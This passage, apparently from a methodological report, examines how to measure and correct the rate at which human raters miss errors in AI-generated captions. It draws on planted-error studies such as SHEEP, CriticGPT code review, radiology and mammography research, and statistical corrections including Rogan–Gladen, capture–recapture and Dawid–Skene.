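Researchers often plant equal numbers of each error type so they can measure each one. Mickus and colleagues, for example, asked their writers to split errors evenly among four types. But their AI judge flagged misread text and wrong counts much less often than inventions and mischaracterizations in the models' own outputs. Average recall on a balanced test can therefore differ from recall on natural errors, even if planted and natural errors of each type are equally hard to catch.

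Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying the recall for each type by that type's share of natural errors and adding the results. In this invented example, half of the natural errors are of the type that raters find hardest:

| Error type | Recall | Share of planted errors | Share of natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 85% | 25% | 10% |
| Wrong attribute | 70% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong count | 55% | 25% | 20% |
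| Wrong spatial relation | 35% | 25% | 50% |

The balanced test gives an average recall of 61%. With the natural shares, recall is

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.35 = 0.51.

Raters who seem to miss about four errors in ten would actually miss about half.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it depends on the 25% of planted errors that concern spatial relations. With 25 planted errors of each type, the reweighted figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with about 9 if the 100 errors were planted in the natural proportions. But a balanced test measures each type about equally well, and the team can reuse the results if a new captioning model makes a different mix of errors.

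The natural shares should come from an expert review of a random sample, because the raters' own marks underrepresent the types of error they often miss. In the example, raters catch 85% of invented objects but only 35% of wrong spatial relations, so spatial errors make up only 34% of the errors they find. Using the shares among those errors would give a recall of 57% instead of 51%.

### Errors that several raters miss

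Teams often show the same caption to two raters and count an error as found if either of them marks it. If each rater catches 60% and their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

Raters' misses are rarely independent, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each rater catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each rater catches 30%. Each rater's recall is then 60%. Together, two such raters catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. They miss 25% of the errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. A third rater of the same kind would raise the total caught to 83%, compared with 94% under independence.

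Shared difficulty also widens the interval around a measured recall. Suppose the 90 results came from three raters who each saw the same 30 planted errors, with this mix of easy and hard ones. The results would contain about as much information as 51 independent ones, so the interval around 60% would run from about 46% to 72%, instead of 50% to 70%. A team that wants to know how raters do on errors in general learns more from 90 different errors than from 30 errors each shown to three raters.

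Correlated misses also cause trouble for capture–recapture, the general name for Hyman's method of estimating a total from what two people both found:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found.

Suppose there are 100 natural errors, half easy and half hard as above. Each rater finds 60. Both find about 40.5 of the easy errors and 4.5 of the hard ones, or 45 in all. The formula gives an estimated total of 60 × 60 / 45, or 80 errors. Together the two raters find 75 different errors, so the team would conclude that only five remain when there are actually 25.

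The estimate is too low because the errors the raters caught in common are mainly easy ones. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) finds that widely used estimates from 1951 are often too small for a different reason, the mathematics of the formula. The 1951 version also gives about 80 in this example.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) estimates how many errors remain in a dataset after crowd workers have checked it, using a related technique that ecologists developed to estimate the number of species. Its basic version assumes that workers never mark a correct record as wrong. If each of the two raters above also raised ten false alarms, none of them shared, the formula would give 70 × 70 / 45, or about 109. This is closer to the true total of 100, but only because the upward bias from false alarms and the earlier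 downward bias partly cancel. A team should check the marks for false alarms before using them in the formula.

More raters can help, because the pattern of who found what gives some information about how much errors differ in difficulty. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates in software inspection, but many annotation projects can't afford four raters per caption. The rating tool should also record which errors each rater found, not just how many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where the number of defects found by both of two inspectors is unknown, but notes that capture–recapture should be more precise when that number is available.

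Planted errors let the team count the errors that everyone missed, which capture–recapture cannot do. If the two raters also check 100 planted errors with the same mix of easy and hard ones, both will find about 45, each will find about 15 that the other misses, and both will miss about 25. The team would not see those last 25 if the errors were natural, but because it planted them, it can measure the pair's joint recall of 75% without assuming that the raters' misses are independent.

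The overlap between the two raters on natural errors can also help check whether the planted errors are realistic. Of the 60 planted errors that one rater found, the other found 45, or 75%. If the planted errors resemble natural ones, the percentage for natural errors should be similar. If it were 90%, the natural errors would probably divide more sharply into ones that nearly everyone catches and ones that nearly everyone misses, and the joint recall of 75% might be too high for them. The team already has the marks needed for this check, but a similar overlap would not prove that the planted errors are realistic, because different mixes of easy and hard errors can produce the same overlap.

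## What people have been measured to catch

The SHEEP dataset, built by Mickus and colleagues, is closer to a test of caption raters than studies of code review or radiology are. It includes 400 answers to questions about images, each written by a person to contain a visible mistake. After translation, there were 1,600 of these answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian, and three annotators looked for errors in each answer.

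### How SHEEP's writers planted their mistakes

The writers had to imitate a language model without using one. They were told to write plausible answers that were grammatical and self-consistent apart from the mistake. An annotator had to be able to find the mistake by looking at the image, without searching the web. Very short answers were discouraged because they would contain little besides the mistake.

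The instructions suggested mistakes about background objects, spatial relations and details that the question had not asked about. They also encouraged writers to think about what might confuse a model. For example, a model may well write that a three-legged cat in a photograph has four legs. Writers could try out a model beforehand to learn its style, and could copy habits such as opening with "excellent question!"

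These rules exclude self-contradictions like the one in the ViCrit caption, and leave less room for dispute about whether a statement is false.

The translation software used for French and Italian tended to ignore everything after the first sentence, so any mistake in a later sentence would have been lost. People therefore checked the translations and fixed them where necessary.

The annotators were mostly European university students, about 12 for each language. Each annotated roughly 1,250 answers in a month, working at their own pace, and was paid about €15 an hour. On average, about 100 of those answers were human-written and the rest came from five AI models. The instructions described every answer as a model's output, so annotators had no reason to treat the human-written ones differently. Annotators who found no error had to write "No hallucination" in a comment box, to confirm that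 they had left the answer unmarked on purpose.

The human-written answers had a recognisable style. A simple classifier using only the words could identify them about as well as it could identify answers from Qwen3-VL, one of the five models. An observant annotator might have noticed this style, but some of the models' styles were just as distinctive.

### How many mistakes annotators left unmarked

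Each writer recorded the type of mistake they had made, and Mickus and colleagues compared these labels with the annotators'. If an annotator marked nothing, the comparison lists the label as "none", which means the annotator either missed the mistake or saw the statement and disagreed that it was wrong. The paper names these "none" cases as one of the two main ways writers and annotators differed, but shows how common they were only in a chart. Readers can estimate the share from other published results.

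In the competition that used the SHEEP data, Vázquez and colleagues included a baseline system that never marks anything. It gets full credit for an answer that none of the three annotators marked and no credit for any other, so its score equals the share of answers with no marks. For the human-written answers, this share was 1.3% in English, 2.5% in Italian, 3.0% in French and 4.8% in Chinese, or about 46 of the 1,600 answers (3%) overall.

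Mickus and colleagues also measured how often annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any error. Their measure is 0 when two people agree half the time, as they would by tossing coins, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.57 for the human-written answers, so two annotators disagreed about 21.5% of the time.

These two figures put limits on how often an average annotator marked something:

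1. When three annotators are split on an answer, two of the three possible pairs disagree. Disagreement of 21.5% between pairs therefore means that the annotators were split on about 32% of the answers.
2. All three left about 3% blank, so all three marked something in the remaining 65%.
3. If only one annotator marked something in each of the split answers, the average annotator marked something in 76% of all answers. If two did, the average was 86%.

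An average annotator therefore marked nothing in between 14% and 24% of answers that contained a deliberate mistake. By comparison, when Shekhar and colleagues tested people on short captions with one swapped noun, they missed about 10% of the errors.

Annotators probably caught fewer of the planted mistakes than these figures suggest, because some may have marked a different statement and missed the mistake. The formula that corrects whole-caption rejections for false alarms, (H − F) / (1 − F), gives a recall between 73% and 84% if annotators would have marked something else in 10% of answers anyway, and between 66% and 80% if they would have done so in 30%. We can't tell from SHEEP which is closer, because its human-written set has no clean controls.

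Some unmarked answers may also reflect disagreement rather than oversight. A follow-up could separate the two by showing annotators the mistakes they left unmarked and asking whether they agree that the statements are false.

All three annotators missed the same answer about 3% of the time. If each had missed 14% to 24% of the answers independently of the others, this would have happened only 0.3% to 1.4% of the time, so their misses were not independent. Some mistakes were probably hard for everyone, though differences between annotators could also have contributed.

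The group of annotators may matter as well. The same 400 mistakes appear in all four languages, but all three annotators marked nothing in about 5 answers in English and 19 in Chinese. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Some mistakes may have become less clear in translation, or the Chinese annotators may have been more reluctant to mark anything. Nobody marked anything in 48% of the models' randomly chosen Chinese answers either, compared with 30% of the English ones, although the models may have made fewer mistakes in Chinese.

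### Agreement on planted and natural errors

Annotators agreed less about the models' answers than about the human-written ones, for which agreement was 0.57. Agreement was 0.41 for model answers chosen at random and 0.46 for those an AI judge had selected. Gemma 3's answers came closest to the human-written ones, at 0.50, while agreement on Qwen3-VL's was only 0.30.

By the same arithmetic as before, all three annotators marked something in about two-thirds of the human-written answers that at least one of them marked. For randomly chosen model answers, the share was only about one-third. The one-third figure is rougher because it combines agreement on the whole random set with a count of blank answers from the test set alone.

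Annotators may have agreed more on the planted errors than on natural ones because the planted errors were easier to see or harder to dispute. Writers had to choose mistakes that the image clearly contradicted, whereas models also make unverifiable claims, which two annotators can both notice and still mark differently. The higher agreement shows that the two sets differed in ways that affect people's marks, but it doesn't prove that people miss natural errors more often.

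AI detectors also did better on the human-written answers. Gemma 3 gave 66% of them a label that at least one annotator had chosen, compared with 46% to 57% of each model's answers. In the competition, one of the best English systems had a 0.68 correlation with the annotators' marks on human-written answers and 0.44 on random ones, even though systems could earn credit for leaving an answer blank in about 30% of the random set and almost never in the human-written set.

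Some of the planted mistakes may have been detectable without the image. Vázquez and colleagues list one system, USP, that used only the text. Its correlation on the English human-written answers was 0.37, while the baseline that marked nothing scored 0.01. USP may have picked up clues in how the writers phrased their mistakes. It may also have learned which kinds of words annotators tend to mark, such as numbers and colours, in which case it would often mark the right word without any evidence that the word was wrong.

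Despite these differences, the human-written answers were useful for comparing detectors. Mickus and colleagues tested ten models as judges, each in four languages, and found that the judges' scores on human-written answers correlated with their scores on each model's answers at 0.71 to 0.92. DetailVerifyBench and the airport study likewise suggested that planted errors are better for ranking detectors than for estimating how much people or models miss.

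### Planted bugs at OpenAI

In a 2024 OpenAI study, McAleese and colleagues measured people more directly by asking contractors to review computer code with a known bug in it. The models they tested are now old, but their method of planting bugs and scoring reviews is still useful.

Contractors took a program that ChatGPT had written, usually a short one, and added a subtle bug. They then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. This description served as the answer key.

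To keep the bugs subtle, contractors tested them on an AI critic, a model that writes comments about problems in code. The critic reviewed each altered program three times, and contractors had to confirm that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both its researchers and the critics to catch. The researchers also updated the critic twice during the project, so that contractors had to keep creating bugs that newer versions could miss.

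A similar procedure could help produce difficult errors for image captions. A person would plant an error in a caption, run a detector on the image and caption several times, and keep the error if the detector sometimes missed it. This would make the test harder, but it could also fill it with errors that happen to be difficult for that particular detector.

For the human side of the comparison, other contractors reviewed the altered programs. They came from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They declined 4% of the tasks.

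Contractors then read the description of the planted bug and rated, from 1 to 7, whether each review had found it. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a review, and they never graded their own. Having a known error also made the scoring more consistent. Graders agreed more on whether a review had found the planted bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints.

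Both AI reviewers, an ordinary version of ChatGPT and a specially trained model called CriticGPT, caught substantially more planted bugs than the human contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the exact rates only in a chart. They think the most important reason for the difference was that people wrote fewer comments. The other main reasons they give are that some people lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries and that some of the bugs were very hard to find. They believe some people could beat the models, but consider these contractors representative of those who did this work.

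A review with more comments has more chances to mention the bug and to raise a false alarm. The models complained about nonexistent bugs and trivial matters much more often than people did, so part of their advantage may have come from being more willing to mark things, as Finn's advantage over Eva did in the earlier example.

On bugs that a rater had previously caught, people working with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. They started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted some of these comments, but less often added their own.

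People's reviews were complete less often for the planted bugs than for the previously caught ones, even though the planted bugs were more severe on average. Raters therefore can't count on serious errors being easy to notice. However, the contractors had deliberately made the planted bugs subtle, so severity and visibility may be related differently in natural errors.

The study also includes a small experiment without planted errors. Contractors saw one working and one faulty solution to each of several competition programming problems, where automatic tests can check whether a solution works. They had 20 minutes to choose the working one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell strongly as the problems got harder, and an AI critic's comments made no significant difference. A team could run a comparable test for charts, since it can check answers against the underlying data. This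 would measure how well raters choose between answers rather than how often they notice an error in a single answer.

### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless" but in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and had a contractor review each answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time.

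The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, whereas the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so it doesn't follow that the critiques made people four times as good at finding errors.

An invented example shows that the difference could arise even if critiques did not improve recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 "flawless" answers contain a serious error. A second contractor reviews all 1,000 without help, catches 60 of the errors and raises no false alarms, so 6% of the reviewed answers are found to have an error. CriticGPT flags 250 answers, 60 of which contain a serious error. If contractors reject all of its false alarms, they confirm 60 of the 250 reports, or 24%. Both procedures have a recall of 60%, but with the critic people review only 250 answers instead of 1,000.

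The example also shows why 6% is a poor estimate of how many "flawless" answers contained a serious error. The first rater missed all of these errors, so they are probably harder to catch than average, and a second rater could easily miss many of them too. If the second rater caught only 30% of them, a 6% rate would mean that 20% of "flawless" answers contained a serious error. False alarms by the second rater would instead inflate the 6% figure.

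If a team has a second person review the captions that the first rater accepted, it needs to know what share of the remaining errors that person catches before it can estimate how many the first rater missed.

### Errors in radiology reports

Doctors have also searched for planted errors in radiology reports, the written descriptions of medical scans. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Gertz and colleagues that tested error detection in 200 reports. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, matching human readers according to the review, so the human readers probably missed about one error in six.

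This is a relatively high catch rate, but the readers were looking for errors in text. Typical mistakes in radiology reports include writing "left" instead of "right", leaving something out, and adding a statement that does not belong. A careful reader can sometimes find these without seeing the scan, for example when a fracture is in the left wrist in one sentence and the right wrist in another.

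In another study that Yi and colleagues describe, a program called ATARI checked 898 reports for confusion between left and right. It was accurate for 97.4% of the reports when it used only text, and for 98.3% when it also used images. This suggests that a checker can often find such errors from the text alone. Caption raters can rarely do so. For example, a rater who reads "a cup stands behind the plate" has to look at the image to learn that the cup is actually beside it.

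A checker's flags can also look more reliable on a test set with planted errors than they would be in ordinary work. Yi and colleagues report that GPT-4 detected 82% of clinically significant errors, with a false-alarm rate of 8%. Suppose a human reader has the same rates and checks 1,000 reports, half of which contain an error. The reader correctly flags 410 reports and wrongly flags 40, so 91% of the flags are right. But Yi and colleagues write that only 3% to 5% of reports contain an error in practice. If 4% do, the reader correctly flags about 33 reports and wrongly flags 77, so 30% of the flags are right.

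This calculation assumes that the reader's recall stays the same, but recall might well fall, since people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

### Wrong suggestions and mammograms

A rater reads a caption while deciding what the image shows, so a false caption might influence what they see. Research on mammograms gives some reason to worry about this. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors who use AI, covers this experiment and another study in which accuracy fell when the AI missed a cancer.

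Training may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez also describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had been taught about AI and its limits. The review treats the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or designs with important weaknesses.

Caption raters might be more sceptical of AI output than doctors are, because a rater's task is to find fault with the caption, while a doctor uses an AI suggestion to help reach a diagnosis. But a rater who has just read "three people" may still glance at the café table and see the number they expect. A team could test this by asking some raters to count the people before reading the caption and others to read it first, then comparing how many false counts each group catches.

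The mammogram results are more directly relevant when a rating tool highlights possible errors. If raters rely on the highlights, they may miss errors that the tool has not found. Contractors working with CriticGPT seldom added to its comments, which is consistent with this, although they may have had little to add. A test of raters who use such a tool should therefore include planted errors that the tool misses, and the team should report recall on them separately.

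Relying on a tool might also weaken raters' own skills. In one study that Sánchez describes, doctors examined the colon with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterward. The study had no control group, so something else that changed between the two periods may explain the drop.

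AI support can also help people catch more. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, mammograms were randomly assigned to standard reading by two people or to reading with AI support. Standard reading found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening. Counting those later cancers as missed gives an estimated recall of 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%. Recall with AI support was 80.5%. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the higher recall did not come from readers being more willing to suspect cancer.

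These rates come from natural targets, which makes them more realistic than rates from a test with planted ones. But they only approximate the share of visible cancers that readers caught, because some of the later cancers may have been too small to see at screening or may not have existed yet. A false statement in a caption is there from the start, but no later event will reveal that the rater missed it.

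### What carries over to caption raters

Each study differs from caption rating in at least one important way:

| Study | What people checked | Who checked it | What they caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekhar and colleagues | Short captions with a swapped noun | English speakers | About 90% |
| Mickus and colleagues | Answers about images, with one deliberate mistake | Mostly university students | At most 76–86% |
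| McAleese and colleagues | Short programs with a planted bug | Contractors who knew Python | Fewer than AI reviewers |
| Gertz and colleagues | Text of radiology reports | Radiologists | About as many as GPT-4, which caught 82.7% |
| MASAI trial, standard reading | Mammograms | Two readers | About 74% |

A higher percentage in the table may only mean that the targets were easier to see, so the table does not rank how well different people search. The limits for SHEEP also count any mark as a catch. The MASAI figure counts everything that either reader in a pair led the programme to find, so a single reader would probably have caught less.

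Time is one reason not to apply these rates to caption raters. The code reviewers typically took 50 minutes, and at that pace a rater could check only about ten captions in an eight-hour day. SHEEP's annotators set their own pace, but they were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to hurry than they would with a flat fee per caption. The studies do not show how much recall would fall if people had a minute or two per item, but a team can measure this by setting different time limits for groups of raters who check similar captions.

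Expertise does not transfer easily between tasks. A radiologist's knowledge of fractures or a programmer's knowledge of common Python bugs will not help them notice that a cup is beside a plate. For many captions, patience may matter more than specialised knowledge. Charts are different, because a rater who can't read a logarithmic axis may check an answer carefully and still accept a false one.

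The share of items with errors varied even more. Every human-written answer in SHEEP contained a deliberate mistake. The average annotator also marked something in roughly 35% to 50% of the randomly chosen model answers, so annotators had good reason to keep looking. In MASAI, fewer than 1% of women had a cancer that readers found or that appeared before the next screening. GPT-5 captions would fall between the two, with errors in about a quarter.

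SHEEP's answers are also shorter and more focused than many captions. They respond to a question and range from one sentence to a few paragraphs. The images come from collections designed to provoke mistakes, with unusual objects or misleading questions. These could alert annotators to a problem or distract them from a mistake about something else in the picture. SHEEP's results are therefore a weak guide to how many errors a rater would catch in a 770-word caption of an ordinary street.

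None of the studies in the table had people check an answer about a chart or a description of a video. Colonoscopy also involves moving images, and Sánchez describes a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 40.4% of patients when working without AI and in 54.8% when working with it. The researchers assigned patients at random, so the two groups should have had adenomas about equally often, and doctors without AI seem to have missed every adenoma in at least a quarter of the patients who had one. They mostly missed small ones, as raters might miss a brief wave in a video. But unlike raters, who can only replay a recording, the doctors controlled the camera and could go back for another look.

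## How a measured catch rate corrects labels and error counts

A team that has measured its raters' recall and false-alarm rate can use both measurements to correct the raters' results. The total number of errors is the easiest to correct, and the team needs that total to estimate the probability that a particular statement is false.

### Correcting the total

In an invented example, raters check 1,000 statements and flag 160 of them as false. Planted errors and clean controls have put their recall, r, at 60% and their false-alarm rate, f, at 5%. Some of the flags are on false statements and the rest are on correct ones. If p is the share of statements that are false, then

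flag rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

Here, (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) is 0.20, so about 200 of the statements are false. Raters caught 120 of them, missed 80, and wrongly flagged 40 correct statements.

The correction matters most when a team compares two captioning models. Suppose raters flag 16% of each model's statements, so the models look equally accurate before correction. If raters catch only 40% of the second model's errors, its base rate is 0.11 / 0.35, or 31%, compared with 20% for the first. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying the formula to each group separately, using that group's own rates, unless there is reason to think the rates are the same.

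The formula can also give impossible answers. If raters flag only 3% of statements, it gives a base rate of about −4%, because raters should flag 5% of statements even when all of them are correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to an automatic judge, replaces negative results with zero. That is reasonable if the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. A large shortfall suggests that f is wrong, perhaps because the "clean" controls still contained errors that raters rightly flagged.

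### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected figure is less certain than the flag rate because r and f are also estimates. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African health survey tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%.

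Most of that uncertainty comes from the 32 people without HIV. With one false positive among them, the Wilson interval for the false positive rate f runs from under 1% to about 16%. A rate of 5.3% would explain every positive result in the survey.

For raters, the variance of the corrected base rate is approximately

[g(1 − g)/n + p² r(1 − r)/m + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/k] / (r − f)²,

where g is the flag rate, n the number of ordinary statements, m the number of planted errors and k the number of correct statements in the clean controls. With 1,000 ordinary statements, 100 planted errors and 500 correct control statements, the 95% interval around 20% runs from about 14% to 26%. Treating r and f as exact would give 16% to 24%.

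Labeling more ordinary statements can't make up for a small set of test items. With 100,000 ordinary statements and the same test items, the interval still runs from about 16% to 24%. A team that ignored the uncertainty in r and f would report 19.6% to 20.4%.

When errors are rare, the corrected base rate is more sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f, than to recall, r. In the example, overestimating r by one percentage point lowers the corrected base rate by about 0.4 points, while overestimating f by one point lowers it by about 1.5. For a fixed number of test statements, using nearly two correct statements for each planted error gives the narrowest interval. This ratio is easy to reach because a clean caption contains several correct statements.

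The variance formula is only a rough guide. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen based on it performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution. Resampling avoids that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew a random sample of its 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for the judge's two rates from the range that chance would allow, and applied the formula. It repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A team working with captions would resample them whole, since statements about the same picture are not independent.

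The correction becomes unreliable when r is close to f, because the formula divides by r − f. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this difference as Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality. In the example it is 0.55, so an extra percentage point in the flag rate raises the estimate by 1.8 points. If raters caught only 10% of errors and had a false-alarm rate of 5%, an extra point would raise the estimate by 20 points. With the same numbers of statements as before, an estimate of 20% would then have a standard error of about 25 points.

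If r equals f, raters flag false and correct statements equally often. The flag rate is then the same whether 1% or 90% of the statements are false, so no amount of data can reveal the base rate.

### What a single label is worth

The same rates give the probability that a particular statement is false, by Bayes' rule. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out the formulas for medical tests. For a statement that the rater flagged, the probability is

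r p / [r p + f (1 − p)],

and for one that the rater left alone, it is

(1 − r) p / [(1 − r) p + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

In the example, 120 of the 160 flagged statements are false, or 75%. Of the 840 unflagged statements, 80 are false, or 9.5%.

Most datasets would record those 840 labels as "no error", which amounts to an error probability of zero. That would be right only if raters never missed an error. Recording 0.095 for each unflagged statement and 0.75 for each flagged one gives the correct total of 200 errors. People who use the data still can't tell which 80 of the unflagged statements are false, but they won't treat all 840 as verified.

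The chance that a caption contains a missed error grows with the number of statements in it. If a caption has ten unflagged statements, each with a 9.5% chance of being false, and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one is false is about 63%, so a label of "correct" for the whole caption would probably be wrong.

The value of a label also depends on which model wrote the caption. With the base rates that Saito and colleagues found for two captioners, and the same invented raters, the probabilities are:

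| Captions from | Share of statements that are false | Flagged statement is false | Unflagged statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 45% | 3% |
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 81% | 13% |

A flag on one of GPT-5's statements is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a second person should check it before anyone changes the caption.

Recall can also differ by type of error. Suppose raters catch 85% of invented objects but only 35% of wrong spatial relations, and 20% of the statements of each kind are false. An unflagged statement is then false about 4% of the time if it says an object is present, and about 15% of the time if it says where an object is. A team with enough planted errors of each type can give "a vase on the table" and "a cup behind the plate" different probabilities, even if the rater accepted both.

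### Combining several raters

When several raters check the same statement, each answer changes the odds that the statement is false. With the rates above, a flag multiplies the odds by r / f, or 12, and an answer of "no error" multiplies them by (1 − r) / (1 − f), or about 0.42. A base rate of 20% means starting odds of 1 to 4. Two flags raise the probability of an error to 97%, one flag and one "no error" give 56%, and two answers of "no error" lower it to 4%. Raters with different measured rates have different multipliers, so a careful rater's answer changes the odds more.

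A team without test items can try to estimate the rates from the raters' answers alone. Dawid and Skene introduced a model for this in the late 1970s. It gives each rater a separate recall and false-alarm rate and treats the true labels as unknown. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes how to fit it by repeating two calculations:

1. Use the current estimates of the raters' rates and the base rate to calculate the probability that each statement is false.
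2. Use those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the rates. A rater's recall, for example, is the sum of the probabilities for the statements they flagged, divided by the sum for all the statements they checked.

The calculation can start from a majority vote, and it stops when the numbers settle.

The model has no outside source of truth, so it uses agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ana and Ben, the two raters who share a blind spot, marked the same two of the ten false captions in a set of 100. The best fit to their answers is that the set contains two errors and both raters are perfect.

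The team can constrain the model's estimates by entering the true labels of planted errors and clean controls as known. If Ana and Ben each catch 20% of planted errors, the team can also fix each rater's recall at 20%. The model then estimates five or six false captions instead of two. This is still too low because the model treats their misses as independent, which implies that together they catch 36% of errors. Both raters actually catch the same errors, so together they still catch only 20%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to either rater alone gives the right answer, ten.

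If the model keeps re-estimating the rates, thousands of ordinary statements can outweigh a few dozen planted ones and raise the recall estimate again. The team can avoid this by estimating the rates from the test items alone and then holding them fixed.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states the model's central assumption that raters' answers are independent once the true label is known. The error introduced by this assumption grows with the number of raters. The table shows the probability that a statement is false when every rater has answered "no error". The middle column assumes independence, and the last column uses the earlier mix, in which each rater catches 90% of the easy half of the errors and 30% of the hard half.

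| Raters who found no error | If misses are independent | If half of the errors are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.6% |

With five raters, the model would understate the risk by a factor of about eight. Putting the group's joint recall on planted errors into Bayes' rule avoids the assumption.

More detailed models help only partly. With five error types and "no error", a version of Dawid–Skene that also tracks which type of error each rater chooses has to estimate 30 numbers for each rater instead of two. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general form of the model often overfits small datasets.

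Another model, GLAD, adds a term for the difficulty of each item. It sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. If both numbers are positive, the probability never falls below 50%. An error that only 30% of competent raters catch would need a negative β, which would imply that better raters are more likely to miss it. GLAD is therefore better suited to items on which weak raters guess than to errors that most people overlook.

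### Space Warps

Astronomers have used planted items to weight people's answers on a much larger scale. A gravitational lens is a massive object, such as a galaxy, whose gravity bends the light from a more distant object, making that object appear as an arc or as several images. Lenses are rare and easy to confuse with spiral arms. *Space Warps* (2015), by Marshall, Verma and colleagues, describes a website where volunteers searched for lenses in some 430,000 images from a sky survey. The researchers expected the images to contain only about 100.

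The researchers planted simulated lenses by adding arcs or multiple images to real survey pictures. They used survey images in which experts had found no lens as clean controls. Test images made up two in five of the first images a volunteer saw, and later one in ten. Volunteers had to click on the right part of the picture to get credit for a simulated lens, and they learned immediately whether they had been right.

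The software used each volunteer's results on the test images to estimate their recall and false-alarm rate. Every survey image started with a probability of 0.0002 of containing a lens, and each new answer updated it by Bayes' rule. If a volunteer with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reported a lens, the odds would be multiplied by eight. It would take six such reports in a row to raise the probability above 95%, the threshold for calling an image a candidate. Images whose probability fell below one in ten million were withdrawn so that volunteers could look at others.

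A volunteer who clicks at random has a recall equal to their false-alarm rate, so their answers don't affect the estimated labels. A volunteer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the software learns to reverse their answers.

The method is still in use, and Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, give a simple rule that keeps a volunteer's first few results from counting too much:

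estimated rate = (1 + correct answers) / (2 + test images seen).

The rule applies separately to images with and without lenses. New volunteers start at 50% on both, so their answers have no effect. Someone who has found three simulated lenses out of three gets a recall of 80%, not 100%.

About 37,000 volunteers contributed 11 million answers in eight months and reduced the 430,000 images to 3,381 candidates. At the 95% threshold, the system found 94% of the simulated lenses. When Marshall and colleagues ignored the test results and gave every volunteer the same fixed reliability, the system always found fewer than 80%. In a second round with harder images, it found fewer than 60% with equal weights and about 90% with measured weights.

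These gains may be larger than a caption team could expect. Around ten people typically judged each image before the software reached a decision, whereas a caption may get only one or two raters. The volunteers' answers also may not have been fully independent, because they could read each other's comments on an image before answering.

### When the measured recall is wrong

The survey also contained real lenses that computer searches had already found, so the researchers could check the 94% recall figure. In *Space Warps II* (2015), More, Verma and colleagues report that volunteers found 39 of 59 known lenses, or 66%, in the first round. If volunteers had found 100 real lenses, 94% recall would imply that they had missed about six, while 66% recall would imply that they had missed about 50.

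The gap arose partly because the researchers had removed simulated lenses that would be hard to see. Many of the missed real lenses had faint arcs close to a bright galaxy. A program had found them by subtracting the galaxy's light, but the volunteers saw only the original pictures. Some lenses were also missed by chance, because they had gone mostly to volunteers whose answers carried little weight. When the researchers reran the analysis with only the more influential answers and a lower threshold, they recovered about a third of the missed lenses. The 66% isn't the true recall for all real lenses either, because the 59 included only lenses that a program could find.

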